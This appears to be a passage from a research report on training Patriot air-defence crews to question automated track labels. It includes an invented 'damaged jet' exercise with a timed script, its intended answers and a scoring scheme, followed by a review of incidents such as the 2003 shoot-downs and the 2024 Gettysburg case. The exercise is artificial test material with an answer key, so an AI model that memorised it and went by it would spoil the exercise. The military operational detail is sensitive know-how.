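This run uses the damaged jet, and its places and figures are invented. The battery is in semi-automatic mode with its launchers ready. The crew has been briefed that two friendly jets will return from the east at about minute five, on a route north of the battery. The map shows an emergency airfield 15 kilometres to the west. The instructors have set 6:00 as the last safe moment to fire at the first threat and 8:15 for the second.

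| Time | What the crew sees or hears | What a good crew does |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Light friendly traffic, all answering IFF | Agrees how long it could watch a suspected missile before it had to fire |
| 3:00 | An unknown aircraft appears 70 km to the east, 8 km up, flying at 250 metres per second. It does not answer IFF | Asks whether it could be one of the returning jets |
| 4:15 | The communications operator gets a message that one returning jet has electrical trouble and may divert | Reads the message aloud |
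| 5:00 | The track, now 40 km away, turns towards the battery and descends. The label changes to "anti-radiation missile", and the computer recommends firing | Asks what launched the missile, since no track has split in two |
| 5:20 | The speed is still 250 metres per second. There is still no IFF reply | Asks the battalion where the damaged jet is going, and decides what would make it fire |
| 5:40 | The battalion answers that the jet is heading for the emergency airfield, but does not know its exact position | Holds fire and keeps watching |
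| 6:30 | The track levels out and passes to one side. The label changes back to "aircraft" | Reports the wrong label to the battalion |
| 7:30 | Two ballistic missiles appear, heading for a defended town. A second radar shows both | Confirms them quickly and fires before 8:15 |
| 10:00 | The run ends | |

At 5:00 the label, the silence, the turn and the descent all suggest an attack. But the object had been flying like an aircraft for two minutes, it has not accelerated, nothing on the screen could have launched it, and its path leads over the battery to the emergency airfield.

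A crew that rejects the missile label must still ask whose aircraft it is tracking, because an enemy jet could fly the same path at the same speed. The message and the battalion's answer make a friendly jet much more likely but do not prove it, so the crew should also agree on what would change its mind. For example, it might decide to fire if the object suddenly accelerates or a second track separates from it.

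The two ballistic missiles test whether the crew can trust the system again a minute after it was wrong. Without them, a crew could get a perfect result by doing nothing for ten minutes.

### Scoring the decision and the reasoning

The instructors score two outcomes: whether the crew spared the jet, and whether it fired at both missiles in time. They also tick off six responses:

- Somebody reads out the message about the damaged jet before the crew decides.
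- Somebody compares the new label with the track's earlier behaviour.
- The crew states how long it can wait.
- The crew checks whose aircraft it might be, by asking the battalion, comparing it with the returning flight or following its path on the map.
- The crew states what would make it fire.
- The crew confirms the two later missiles without missing the deadline.

Suppose that to pass, a crew must get both outcomes right and make at least four of the six responses. In one crew, the officer freezes at 5:00, nobody speaks, and the jet levels out before anyone acts. The crew then handles the missiles well. It fails because it got both outcomes right but made only one of the six responses.

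A second crew gives every response except the first. The communications operator leaves the message in the log, the officer doesn't call the battalion until 5:50, and the crew fires at 6:00, before the battalion answers. The crew gives five responses but shoots down a friendly jet, so it also fails.

If the instructors combined the scores, the crews would get three and six points out of eight, and the crew that shot down the jet would have the higher total. Separate scores are more useful for choosing the next run. The first crew needs practice in questioning a label aloud, perhaps in a run with a false track. The second needs a run in which the communications operator again holds the decisive fact. For example, the data link could fail, leaving a text message as the only warning.

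Over the whole course, instructors should count friendly aircraft shot down and real missiles let through separately, as signal-detection scoring requires.

### How soon a scenario wears out

Hawley and colleagues say that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same trainees, who recognise it and begin to "game" it. They cite no study for the number, so it is best read as an estimate from experience. It applies to training value in general, whereas a surprise works only once, and may not work even then if another crew has talked about it.

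Even if each were used three times, the 16 surprise scenarios would give a crew only 48 runs, enough for 12 weeks at four runs a week, so instructors need a way to produce more. Stretton and Johnston proposed software that would offer variations of an event by changing the approach path, the point of origin, the type of track, or its height, course and speed. Counting height, course and speed as one feature, three settings for each of the four features would give 81 versions of one event (3 × 3 × 3 × 3).

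Most of the 81 variants would pose the same problem in a different place, so the crew could reuse last week's answer. A new variant is more useful if it changes which check works or whether the crew should fire. For example, an enemy aircraft could replace the damaged jet and follow the same path after a real message about a diversion.

Writing such variants takes time. Specialists ashore typically took weeks to produce a scenario and its supporting documents, and the Navy researchers wanted trainers aboard ship to be able to do it in under four hours. A language model could draft the briefing, the radio messages and the background traffic much faster. Instructors would still have to check every flight path and make sure that the clues support the intended answer. They would also have to check that the drafts pose different problems, because ten drafts may repeat one problem with different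 place names.

To test whether machine-drafted scenarios train crews well, researchers could train some crews on them and others on scenarios written by instructors, then compare both groups on a class of anomaly that neither had practised. This would be a fairer test than asking specialists how realistic the drafts look, which would not settle the question.

### How much realism the crew needs

Hawley and Mares point out that simulators, games and virtual environments become training only when people use them for relevant practice with feedback. The amount of realism should therefore depend on what the crew is practising.

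The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer was deliberately simple. It showed still radar pictures and a single page of data, and trainees operated no switches. Symbols moved a little from one picture to the next, with fast objects moving farther than slow ones. Even so, 18 of the 20 soldiers who tried it called the scenarios realistic, and 15 called them challenging. Graves and colleagues concluded that practising decisions may not require a close copy of a classified system, although nobody tested the soldiers afterwards at a real console.

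Putting the data on a single page also removed the task of searching for it. Patriot operators have to work through several switches and tabs to find information. An operator who has always seen the speed, path and maintenance faults side by side may not think to look for them during an attack. A battalion could use still pictures to teach the reasoning, then move to a simulator in which the crew has to search for the same clues, share them and keep to the time limit.

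Even the simplest version of the scenario should use clues that conflict in a way that could really happen, send each clue to the operator who would normally receive it, and give the crew about as much time as they would have in service. Instructors should also state the rules for opening fire, because batteries follow different procedures.

The setting can be fictional. Evaluators from the Army's travelling team advised Graves and colleagues to invent the countries, keep the battle over land and away from US borders, and avoid any resemblance to a real contingency or to the defence of the American homeland. This protects classified plans and makes outsiders who overhear an exercise message less likely to mistake it for news.

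### Coaching without giving the surprise away

Much of the unit training that Hawley and colleagues observed resembled free play. Crews fought through a scenario without close supervision and got little useful feedback. The researchers contrast this with deliberate practice, in which an expert watches closely, corrects mistakes and has the trainee try again. They also want trainees to practice each skill in several scenarios, which free play does not guarantee.

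An American academy for air traffic controllers reportedly has about two instructors for every student. One coaches the student in real time while the other checks individual skills. The instructors are retired controllers.

A surprise run cannot copy this completely, because a coach who says "check the speed" gives away the answer. Instructors could stay silent during the run, review it immediately afterwards, and then restart the scenario from 5:00 so that the crew can practise the response it missed. The repeat should not count towards the score, because it is no longer a surprise.

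The programme would need at least two instructors for each crew. One plays the battalion and the neighbouring batteries, while the other observes. The first instructor needs a script of what each post knows and how long it takes to answer. Without it, the instructor can solve the problem for the crew by replying too quickly or too helpfully, and may give different crews different tests by improvising.

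Finding these instructors may be the hardest part. Hawley and Mares want people with recent experience of the job who can also teach, and warn that experience alone is not enough. Graves and colleagues found that Patriot batteries had no official post for a trainer. Someone with other duties did the work, often with little or no preparation, and relied on personal experience or whatever materials the unit had. Written responses would help such a trainer run the exercise fairly, but they would help much less when a crew asks why the computer mislabelled the jet. The scenario's writers should therefore give the trainer an explanation of the fault.

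### A review that starts before the crew knows the answer

Hawley and colleagues want the after-action review to explain why each decision was right or wrong, which is harder once everyone knows what happened. A crew that has just learned the track was a friendly jet tends to remember having had doubts.

The review of the damaged-jet run could therefore begin with each operator writing down, before the instructors reveal the answer, what the track probably was, how sure they were at 6:00, and which facts they relied on. The instructors would then replay the minute from 5:00 to 6:00 and show what was on each operator's screen and in the message log. The crew could see that one person had the decisive message while another was asking for it.

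Next the instructors reveal the answer and discuss the reasoning. The crew that froze needs to hear that it was lucky. The crew that shot down the jet needs to hear that it asked good questions, and that reading out the message could have given it the answer a minute earlier. If a crew does everything well and still gets the wrong result, the instructors should tell it that its method was sound, or it may abandon that method.

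The last part of the review compares this event with others like it. Hawley and Mares draw on Donald Norman's idea that people become experts partly through reflection, by exploring a subject in depth and comparing cases. An instructor might ask which earlier run was most like this one and how the two differed, or what else could make a friendly aircraft look like a missile. The instructor can then ask for a cause that nobody in the room has seen in an exercise.

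### When people take an exercise for an attack

Surprise exercises can be dangerous because people outside the exercise, or even inside it, may think the attack is real. On 9 November 1979, data from a test scenario got into the live warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, and warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles and called off the alert within minutes. NORAD later built a separate facility for testing software away from the live system.

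On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency falsely warned the whole state by phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was on its way. The Federal Communications Commission traced the alert to an unannounced drill that a night supervisor had started at the change of shift. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the departing night staff, and so was not in place to supervise the day staff who received it.

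The recorded message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the words "this is not a drill". One officer said he heard only those words and believed the attack was real, although his colleagues understood it was an exercise. The software let him send a live alert alone after a single confirmation. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because it had not prepared one.

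In both cases people could reach the live system from the test or drill. A mistake of this kind at a missile battery could launch a weapon, and Patriot's built-in training mode runs on the weapon's own consoles. People can also mistake a real event for part of an exercise. When civilian controllers reported a hijacking to the US military on the morning of 11 September 2001, during a large air-defence exercise, the military first asked whether this was "real-world or exercise".

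The lesson for unbriefed surprises is to hide what will happen in the exercise but never the fact that it is an exercise. Several precautions follow:

- Instructors run surprises on a simulator with no connection to live launchers or warning networks. If they have to use a real console, two people first confirm that it cannot send a launch command.
- The crew in training has no live duty, and another crew covers the real airspace.
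- Every supervisor, neighbouring unit and higher post that might hear the exercise knows when it starts, when it ends and who is taking part. Nobody starts one during a change of shift.
- Every exercise message says that it is one, and no script contains "this is not a drill".
- Everyone knows a code word that stops the exercise if something real happens.
- The unit has a correction ready to send in case a message gets out.
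- Before a console returns to live duty, two people check that no exercise tracks, settings or orders remain on it.

These precautions make the exercise somewhat less surprising, because the crew knows that nobody is in danger. The loss is small, since the crew can still be wrong about the track.

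## What have armed forces changed in their training since 2003?

The US Army followed part of the advice it received after 2003. It added incidents like the two shoot-downs to Patriot training and taught crews to question the computer's labels, but it hardly lengthened the training or changed how it taught the air battle. Crews preparing to go overseas began to face surprises in their exercises but still had few real decisions to make. In 2024 a US Navy ship shot down one of the Navy's own jets, and Navy investigators found that the ship and its strike group had trained together too little.

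### What the Army changed

The earliest change was an order issued during the war. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence, according to Hawley, so a battery needed specific permission for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

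An order like this does not improve a crew's judgement, and it can leave the crew with fewer decisions to practise. Graves and colleagues, who studied Patriot training while developing their Cognitive Skills Trainer, found that strict rules of engagement for some deployments replaced decisions crews could have made with fixed procedures or requests for permission.

The Army also replaced the weapon's standby arrangement, which had failed on 2 April 2003, with a setting called Weapon Safe that required operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, as Hawley explained in Armed Forces Journal. His team was mildly surprised to find that design changes increased the need for training, because crews had to learn new ways of using the system.

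Hawley thought the most important change might be in attitude, since the Army now accepted that Patriot was not always right. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training. They also encouraged trainees to question the system and taught them how to confirm or reject its classification and identification of a track.

Querying is probably the more valuable addition, because an operator can do it with any doubtful track. Hawley described most of the changes as add-ons to older courses and said the Army had not adopted the new training approaches that researchers had recommended. Operators still moved on before they had spent enough time managing air battles to become truly proficient.

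Hawley reports that when the Army tested new Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when unexpected events put operators in situations they had not seen or trained for. This is what one would expect from Rasmussen's warning if crews had learned the old surprises as drills. However, Hawley gives no figures, and software faults may have caused some of the incidents.

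### What the tests of new software found

Hawley's team had watched one of these tests closely. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, an Army unit prepared to test Post-Deployment Build 6, a software upgrade that addressed many of the problems the war had exposed. Hawley and Mares report that the unit completed its training events but that individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives, so a commander who tracked only completed events would have thought the training was on schedule.

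Hawley and Mares give no scores, so it is unclear how far short the crews fell. They were also judging a programme that had not followed their recommendations. But the Pentagon's independent test office reached much the same view. In comments on a later Patriot test, its director, Michael Gilmore, said the system's growing complexity required "a higher level of operator expertise that exceeds the current Army training standard". In its annual report for 2013, after a test of the next major software version, the office again called the training inadequate for complex engagements. It added that many of the test unit's experienced operators had left for THAAD, a newer missile-defence system, before the test.

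The Army is now replacing Patriot's control stations with the Integrated Battle Command System, which links different types of radar and launcher in one network. Crews should find it easier to check whether a second radar shows the same object, but they will also have to understand the weaknesses of several sensors instead of one. Hawley and Mares predicted in 2007 that integrated air defence would make the operator's job even more demanding.

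The Army tried a different kind of training, built around deliberate practice under an expert coach. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School demonstrated it with soldiers from an operational unit, using stand-alone trainers, new lessons and expert operators as instructors. Hawley reported positive results, though without scores or a comparison group.

Units could later acquire the stand-alone trainers, but there was little follow-up on the coaching, which his team considered the most important part. Buying a simulator is easier than finding expert operators with time to teach on it.

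### Surprises in the certification exercises

By the mid-2010s, some Patriot crews were facing surprises in exercises that they had not been briefed on. In a project that ran from 2014 to 2016, Graves and colleagues watched two exercises run by the Standardized Patriot Evaluation and Assessment Reporting (SPEAR) team, which certifies battalions before they deploy overseas. An exercise could last up to two weeks, sometimes with a break in the middle for the unit to work on its weaknesses.

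Crews fought three or four simulated battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes. Role players acted as higher headquarters over realistic radio links, while observers followed the crews' actions and conversations. A review followed each battle, and the team adjusted later ones to give crews more practice at whatever had gone badly.

Retired Patriot warrant officers and sergeants ran the simulation. They could insert a novel event at short notice when an observer wanted to make a teaching point, and they changed scenarios in response to what crews said over the radio. This is close to what the Defense Science Board had asked for, because a crew cannot deduce an event from the exercise plan if someone invented it only minutes earlier.

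Certification within a unit is more predictable. Soldiers work through 12 increasingly difficult groups of tasks, called "gunnery tables". Hawley and Mares describe one battalion's programme, in which new soldiers had 90 days to finish the basic tables, 180 days to certify with a crew at Table VIII and 270 days to reach Table XII. Graves and colleagues found that crews often repeated a particular drill until they were proficient.

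Hawley and Mares liked the programme's gradual structure, but warned commanders not to assume that a certified crew was qualified. They also wanted "no rubber rulers" in evaluations, presumably meaning that standards shouldn't be loosened when a crew needs to pass. Loosening them is tempting because a Patriot battery must have at least two certified crews to count as ready.

The SPEAR exercises were better than repeated drills but had the same problem. The SPEAR team based its scenarios on the gunnery tables, and Graves and colleagues still classed the exercises as evaluations of procedure. Real decisions came up only once or twice a day, so ten full days of exercises would give a crew only 10 to 20.

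The exercises also prepared crews mainly for the worst case, an intense attack by a capable enemy. Graves and colleagues list variations including likely enemy tactics, damaged communications and fighting in chemical protection suits, but not a friendly aircraft with the wrong label. A crew could do well in these exercises and still be unprepared for a situation like Iraq in 2003, where most aircraft were friendly.

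### How long operators take to qualify

Longer training would give crews more time for unfamiliar cases. In 2006 Hawley and colleagues compared how long it took to qualify on Patriot in the United States and Israel with how long it took to become an American en-route air traffic controller, who directs aircraft between airports.

| Job | Path to qualification | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About four months of Patriot courses, then as little as four months in a unit | About 8 months |
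| US Patriot tactical control assistant | Nearly five months of courses, more than half on maintenance, then as little as four months in a unit | About 9 months |
| Israeli senior tactical control officer | 15 months of courses and at least 16 months in units | At least 31 months |
| US en-route air traffic controller | Four months at an academy, then two to three years of apprenticeship | 28 to 40 months |

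The American Patriot figures are estimates from conversations with specialists, and they describe the fastest route. The Israeli figure is also a minimum, but it covers a different career path. An Israeli officer began as an assistant, became a sergeant, and was then selected for officer training, so the 31 months include a three-month general course for new officers. Hawley and colleagues did not claim that either comparison gave the right length for American training, and they had no figures showing that operators who trained longer made fewer mistakes.

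The two slower systems also differed from Patriot's in how they tested and retrained people. Israeli operators took regular practical exams after they qualified, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. American controllers had to pass aptitude tests before they started. Those who moved to another centre had to repeat their on-the-job training there, although experienced controllers could finish faster. An army could adopt some of these practices without tripling the length of its courses.

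Graves and colleagues' description of Patriot training a decade later supports Hawley's view that it had barely grown. The enlisted operators' course lasted 20 weeks, compared with 19 in the earlier report. New lieutenants had a 12-week technical phase, which also covered other air-defence subjects because most lieutenants were going to units without Patriot. The two reports may have counted the officers' course differently, but there is no sign that it had grown.

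The Army's Patriot warrant officers had more preparation. They were experienced sergeants before they took a 35-week course in tactics, maintenance and logistics, and the Army preferred candidates with at least two years as an operator's assistant or in a similar job. Warrant officers could serve as tactical control officers, and several told the researchers they had, but a lieutenant held the post in every crew the researchers watched. The Army could therefore improve some crews by giving the post to warrant officers, although it would have to find other people to do their existing work.

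Frequent moves make the shortage of experience worse. Hawley found that Patriot units had high turnover, partly because of two ongoing wars and partly because of the Army's normal personnel system. Longer courses would achieve less if soldiers left soon after they became useful. Teamwork training may make up for some of the loss. Hawley and Mares cite research by Grubb and others on Army helicopter crews, in which training in crew coordination worked as well as keeping the same crews together.

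### Are 5,000 hours of practice necessary?

In their report, Hawley and Mares turned Norman's estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice into the "5,000-hour rule" and said there is no way to avoid it. The number is much less certain than that suggests. Hawley and colleagues had already cited Ericsson and Charness's estimate of 10,000 hours, and said the difference depends on what one means by an expert.

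The answer also depends on what counts as practice. Hawley and Mares count everything relevant, from classroom lessons to time on the job. On this basis the Israeli officers and the air traffic controllers, who prepared for more than two years, both pass the mark. But their months of preparation included other duties, so they probably spent far fewer hours practising difficult decisions.

A crew would need almost seven years to spend 5,000 hours in simulated battles, even if it fought four 45-minute battles every working day (5,000 hours ÷ 3 hours a day = 1,667 days). An operator could also reach 5,000 hours in 417 twelve-hour shifts in front of a quiet screen, but might learn very little about doubtful tracks.

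Later research has weakened the idea that hours of practice determine how good people become. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald found that deliberate practice accounted for 26 per cent of the differences in performance in games, 21 per cent in music, 18 per cent in sport and less than 1 per cent in professions. Ericsson objected that many of the studies had counted activities that were not deliberate practice, because no teacher had designed them to correct a weakness. When he and Harwell reanalysed the data with a stricter definition, practice explained a considerably larger share.

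Patriot crews may still benefit from training despite the result for professions. The analysis concerned why some people in a field perform better than others, not whether beginners improve with coaching, and both practice and performance are hard to measure in most professions. But the result leaves little support for treating 5,000 hours as a threshold. An army would do better to decide what a crew must be able to do with unfamiliar tracks, test the crew on some, and keep training it until it passes. Hawley and colleagues similarly argued that a course should end when trainees reach a standard, not on a fixed date.

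### What US policy requires

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires the armed services to establish training for these weapons and review it periodically. Operators and commanders must learn what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. The services must also certify that operators have received the training.

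Human-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or mass attacks do not need the approval from senior officials that the directive requires for some other autonomous weapons. The rules on training still apply to them.

These rules address one of the failures of 2003, when crews did not know that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile. But they set no minimum training time or level of performance, and do not mention unbriefed surprises. A service could probably comply by adding a lesson on the system's limits to a course made up of drills. The requirement to certify operators also has the problem that Hawley and Mares described, because the value of a certificate depends on the test used to award it.

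Decision aids that use artificial intelligence (AI) may be harder to teach. An operator can learn that Patriot recognises anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile, but an AI aid's developers may be unable to state its criteria so simply. They may also update the aid often, and the unit that tested Patriot's 2006 upgrade struggled to keep up with just one new version.

A short introduction to AI might do harm by leading operators to trust it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. The study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so it cannot show that a course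 would cause over-reliance. But the possibility is a good reason to test operators on wrong advice after a course, instead of assuming that familiarity has made them more careful.

### Later shoot-downs

Other countries have had similar losses since 2003. In February 2019 an Indian missile destroyed an Indian air force helicopter near Srinagar, killing the six airmen aboard and a civilian on the ground. The head of the air force publicly called it a big mistake. Indian newspapers reported that the inquiry had found that the helicopter's IFF was switched off and that the people involved had coordinated poorly.

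In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's civil aviation authority said that the unit had moved and had not realigned its radar properly, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees and the airliner appeared to be coming from a different direction. The operator fired without permission. Canada, which had lost many citizens, rejected the report as incomplete. If this explanation is right, the unit's first mistake was in setting up its equipment, a task well suited to drills. An operator might also have caught the error by checking the bearing of an aircraft whose position was known.

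The American case has the most detailed public findings. Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on F/A-18s from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. One missile brought down a jet. Both crew members ejected safely, and first assessments indicated that one had minor injuries, according to US Central Command's statement in Janes. Another missile narrowly missed a second jet, whose crew felt the aircraft shake and watched the missile fall into the water, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

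The Navy published its investigation a year later. Janes quoted its finding that three things had contributed to the misidentification: the cruiser had too few opportunities to train with the rest of the carrier's strike group, its crew lacked "forceful backup", and the group lacked cohesion. Forceful backup is a naval term for speaking up when a colleague is about to make a mistake, and persisting if the first warning has no effect.

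Press accounts of the investigation differ in emphasis from this. Seck's gives more weight to rushed training and failed equipment, and The War Zone's to the strain on the crew. The strike group had entered the Red Sea seven days before and had launched its first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen a few hours earlier. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew said they had expected.

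Fatigue and fear of another attack could easily have affected the crew's judgement, but the Navy's three-part finding includes neither. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials repeatedly said this incident and three other accidents on the same deployment had been preventable despite the pressure of combat. Training should prepare a crew for the pressure it can expect.

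The finding on joint training is the most useful one for planning surprise scenarios. A cruiser's crew can practise alone with simulated jets, but the simulation will include only the misunderstandings that its writers thought of. If the carrier's staff and pilots take part, the crew can learn how those people behave in practice, including how late they report a change of plan. A Patriot battalion has the same reason to train with the air force whose aircraft it must not shoot down.

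The lack of forceful backup is more troubling, because the Navy had spent years studying this kind of problem in its TADMUS programme. The programme's encouraging results may still be right despite the failure aboard Gettysburg, since a method can work well in trials but not reach every ship, or be lost as trained people leave. A navy could find out which had happened by giving experienced crews an unannounced exercise in which the captain is about to fire at a friendly aircraft, and seeing whether anyone stops him.

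## How far can training make up for the design of the weapon?

A crew member who spots a mistake and shouts a warning can save an aircraft only if there is still time to stop the missile and a control that will stop it. Training provides neither. The most serious argument against relying on training starts here:

1. To correct a machine's mistake, an operator needs to be paying attention, and needs information the machine has not already misread, enough time, and a control that changes the outcome.
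2. In an automated missile battery, at least one of these is often missing.
3. Training cannot supply all of them.
4. So even a well-trained operator will often be unable to correct the mistake.

An operator needs attention, time, a working control and useful outside information, and a hypothetical example shows how much depends on the scarcest. Suppose the first three are each present in 80 per cent of false alarms and useful outside information in only 20 per cent, all independently. The operator then has everything needed in about 10 per cent of false alarms (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). A course that gave every operator perfect attention would raise this to about 13 per cent, while a data link that provided useful outside information in 80 per cent of false alarms would raise it to about 41 per cent.

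### What is missing at the console

People are poor at watching for rare events. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites work by Davies and Parasuraman that found even highly motivated operators find it hard to keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Half an hour is 2 to 4 per cent of a Patriot operator's usual shift on deployment.

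Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to stay alert, but Hawley and colleagues point out that people can fill in a log without thinking about what the entries mean. Shorter watches would probably help more, though they require more operators.

Poor vigilance matters less for noticing the alarm, which is hard to miss. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol and checked it. But an inattentive crew loses track of which aircraft are due back, whether a data link has failed, and what mode the system is in. Training can help with this. Hawley and colleagues cite research from similar jobs in which highly skilled people needed less constant involvement to know what was going on, and recovered that knowledge faster after an interruption.

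Information is harder to supply through training. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then leave a person in place to catch the machine's mistakes. Hawley and colleagues call this the "Catch-22" of supervisory control. The operator can catch those mistakes only with evidence the machine lacked or misread, and the display may have filtered that evidence out. A course can teach a crew to ask whether another radar shows the track, but it cannot connect the battery to another radar. The crew that fired on the Tornado had little information besides the label.

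The British inquiry estimated that the Patriot crew had about one minute to act against the Tornado, while Hawley wrote in 2007 that they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the encounter. A crew could make a radio call in a minute, but ten seconds would only leave time to do what it had already decided to do.

More time does not always help. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, compares the Patriot losses with the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The airspeed indicators froze and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who could not work out what had happened. They had more time than a Patriot crew, but all 228 people aboard died.

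The last requirement is a control that lets the operator change the outcome. According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied supervisory control, ranked automation on a ten-level scale. Patriot's semi-automatic mode roughly matches level five, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. Its automatic mode roughly matches level six, where the operator has a limited time to veto the suggestion.

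If the operator hesitates, a weapon in semi-automatic mode holds fire, but one in automatic mode fires. Teaching operators to doubt the system will therefore save few aircraft in automatic mode unless they also learn to act on a doubt by vetoing the launch within seconds. They can still abort the missile after launch, but they have even less time to do so.

The argument is strongest when an alarm comes without warning at an isolated battery in automatic mode. It is weaker when the crew has had several minutes to watch a track, or when the weapon will not fire without the crew's consent.

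### Hawley's two claims

Hawley concluded from 35 years of work on Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". This seems to imply that better training would put a person back in control. But he also wrote that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation", and he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of work.

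If the second claim is right, even a well-trained crew may sometimes leave the weapon to run itself. Both claims can be true, because training can be necessary without being enough. It might take a crew from catching almost none of the machine's mistakes to catching many of them, but never enough for designers to count on. Hawley seems to have held a similar view. He continued to recommend longer training with "tough cases", but he also called accidents like those of 2003 "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a system's own characteristics make inevitable.

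Hawley does not say how many mistakes a trained crew catches. He based his conclusion on long experience with one weapon and on research into other automated systems. The Army did not have that figure before the war either. Hawley reports that developers assumed operators would make up for Patriot's known classification errors and never tested whether they could.

His scepticism is therefore a good reason not to assume that a person will catch the error. It gives less reason to expect training to fail, because he also thought the Army had never adopted the training he recommended.

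### What crews can do before the alarm

Crews can make some decisions before the last minute, including which mode to use. Sheridan distinguishes sharing control, in which the person and the computer handle different parts of a task at the same time, from trading control, in which one takes over from the other. A Patriot operator who switches to automatic mode for a ballistic missile attack is trading control. Training can teach operators to switch when intelligence points to an attack, and to switch back when many aircraft are returning.

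This gives the operator hours instead of seconds, but it works only if one mode suits everything in the sky. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve Patriot in missile defence and air defence at the same time. A crew facing both could not choose a mode that was both safe for friendly aircraft and fast enough for every missile. The crew would also have to remember which mode it had chosen, and forgetting may have been what went wrong on 2 April 2003.

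Crews can also identify doubtful tracks early. In the damaged-jet exercise, the unidentified aircraft is on the screen for two minutes before the computer labels it a missile. A crew that starts asking about it as soon as it appears has three minutes to decide instead of one.

Early checking would be little help against a false ballistic missile track, which may have no history to examine. It also takes attention during the long quiet periods when people are worst at watching. Instructors could make checking easier by teaching a short routine, such as reviewing every unidentified track at fixed intervals, so that crews do not have to rely on noticing something odd.

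The third and best reply is that nobody has to choose between training and design, since the Defense Science Board recommended changing both together. But anyone who makes it concedes much of the argument, because if training works only alongside better displays and controls, an army that buys the training alone should expect much less from it.

The Army tried one such redesign in its 2006 software test. It added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion's command post, modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser. If the idea worked, this larger team would take over firing decisions from the batteries. Hawley saw this as an implicit admission that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement. He said the Army would first have to show that the new team understood the situation better and could still decide in time. USS Vincennes had a combat information centre when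 it shot down an airliner, so more people and screens don't guarantee good decisions.

### Changing the weapon and the rules

Some changes could have prevented one or both shoot-downs without requiring better judgement from the crew. They differ in how many incoming missiles Patriot would miss as a result. The assessments in the table are rough, partly because accounts of the F/A-18's loss differ on whether Patriot tracked a missile that did not exist or mislabelled the jet.

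| Change | Would it have saved the Tornado? | Would it have saved the F/A-18? | Cost in missed missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second look at each track before firing | Perhaps, if the crew had other evidence to look at | Probably, if the check was separate from readying the launchers | Small in a light attack, large in a heavy one |
| Safe corridors for returning aircraft | Probably, if the crew knew the route and held fire along it | Doubtful, because the system reported a ballistic missile | Any missile that follows a corridor |
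| Working IFF on every aircraft | Yes, according to the British inquiry | Not if the track was false | Almost none, unless the enemy can imitate a reply |
| Automatic mode only when a missile attack is under way | Uncertain | Perhaps, but the false track looked like an attack | Missiles that arrive before the crew changes mode |
| Outside permission for every shot | Probably, if those giving permission knew where the jet was | Probably, for the same reason | Potentially every missile with a short flight |

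Taking a second look would probably have done little harm in Iraq, where nine ballistic missiles in 30 days would not have overwhelmed the crews unless many arrived together. But suppose a battery must fire at 20 missiles within one minute and its crew needs ten seconds to check each one. The crew can check only six in time, and the other 14 get through. Hawley accepted a high level of automation for mass attacks of this kind, in which operators who control the system too closely could be overwhelmed.

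The standby order of 2003 shows how a safeguard meant to allow a second look can fail. The safeguard applied to the launchers instead of the decision to fire, so an order meant only to prepare the launchers removed it before anyone had examined the track. Weapon Safe, which replaced the standby order, applies the safeguard to the engagement. Armed Forces Journal describes Weapon Safe as a step back from fully automated operation.

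Safe corridors tell crews where to expect friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended them as additional protection while the military repaired its encrypted IFF. If a corridor covered 5 per cent of directions and enemy missiles came evenly from all of them, a strict rule against firing into the corridor would let through about one missile in 20. An enemy who discovered the corridor could send many more that way. Exempting ballistic missiles from the rule would have protected the towns and bases behind Patriot in Iraq, but not an F/A-18 that the computer had mistaken for a ballistic missile. Most of the remaining risk would fall on the battery, because anti-radiation missiles aim at its radar.

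Better identification would lead to the fewest missed missiles, and in the Tornado case it has the strongest evidence behind it. But it takes money and time, and a transponder on an aircraft protects against only some mistakes. Working transponders would not have prevented the third friendly-fire incident that the Science Board counted in Iraq, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that had been mistaken for an enemy one.

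The most drastic safeguard is to require outside permission to fire, as the Air Force did after the second shoot-down. If that rule had applied from the first day and permission had always come too late, all nine missiles could have got through.

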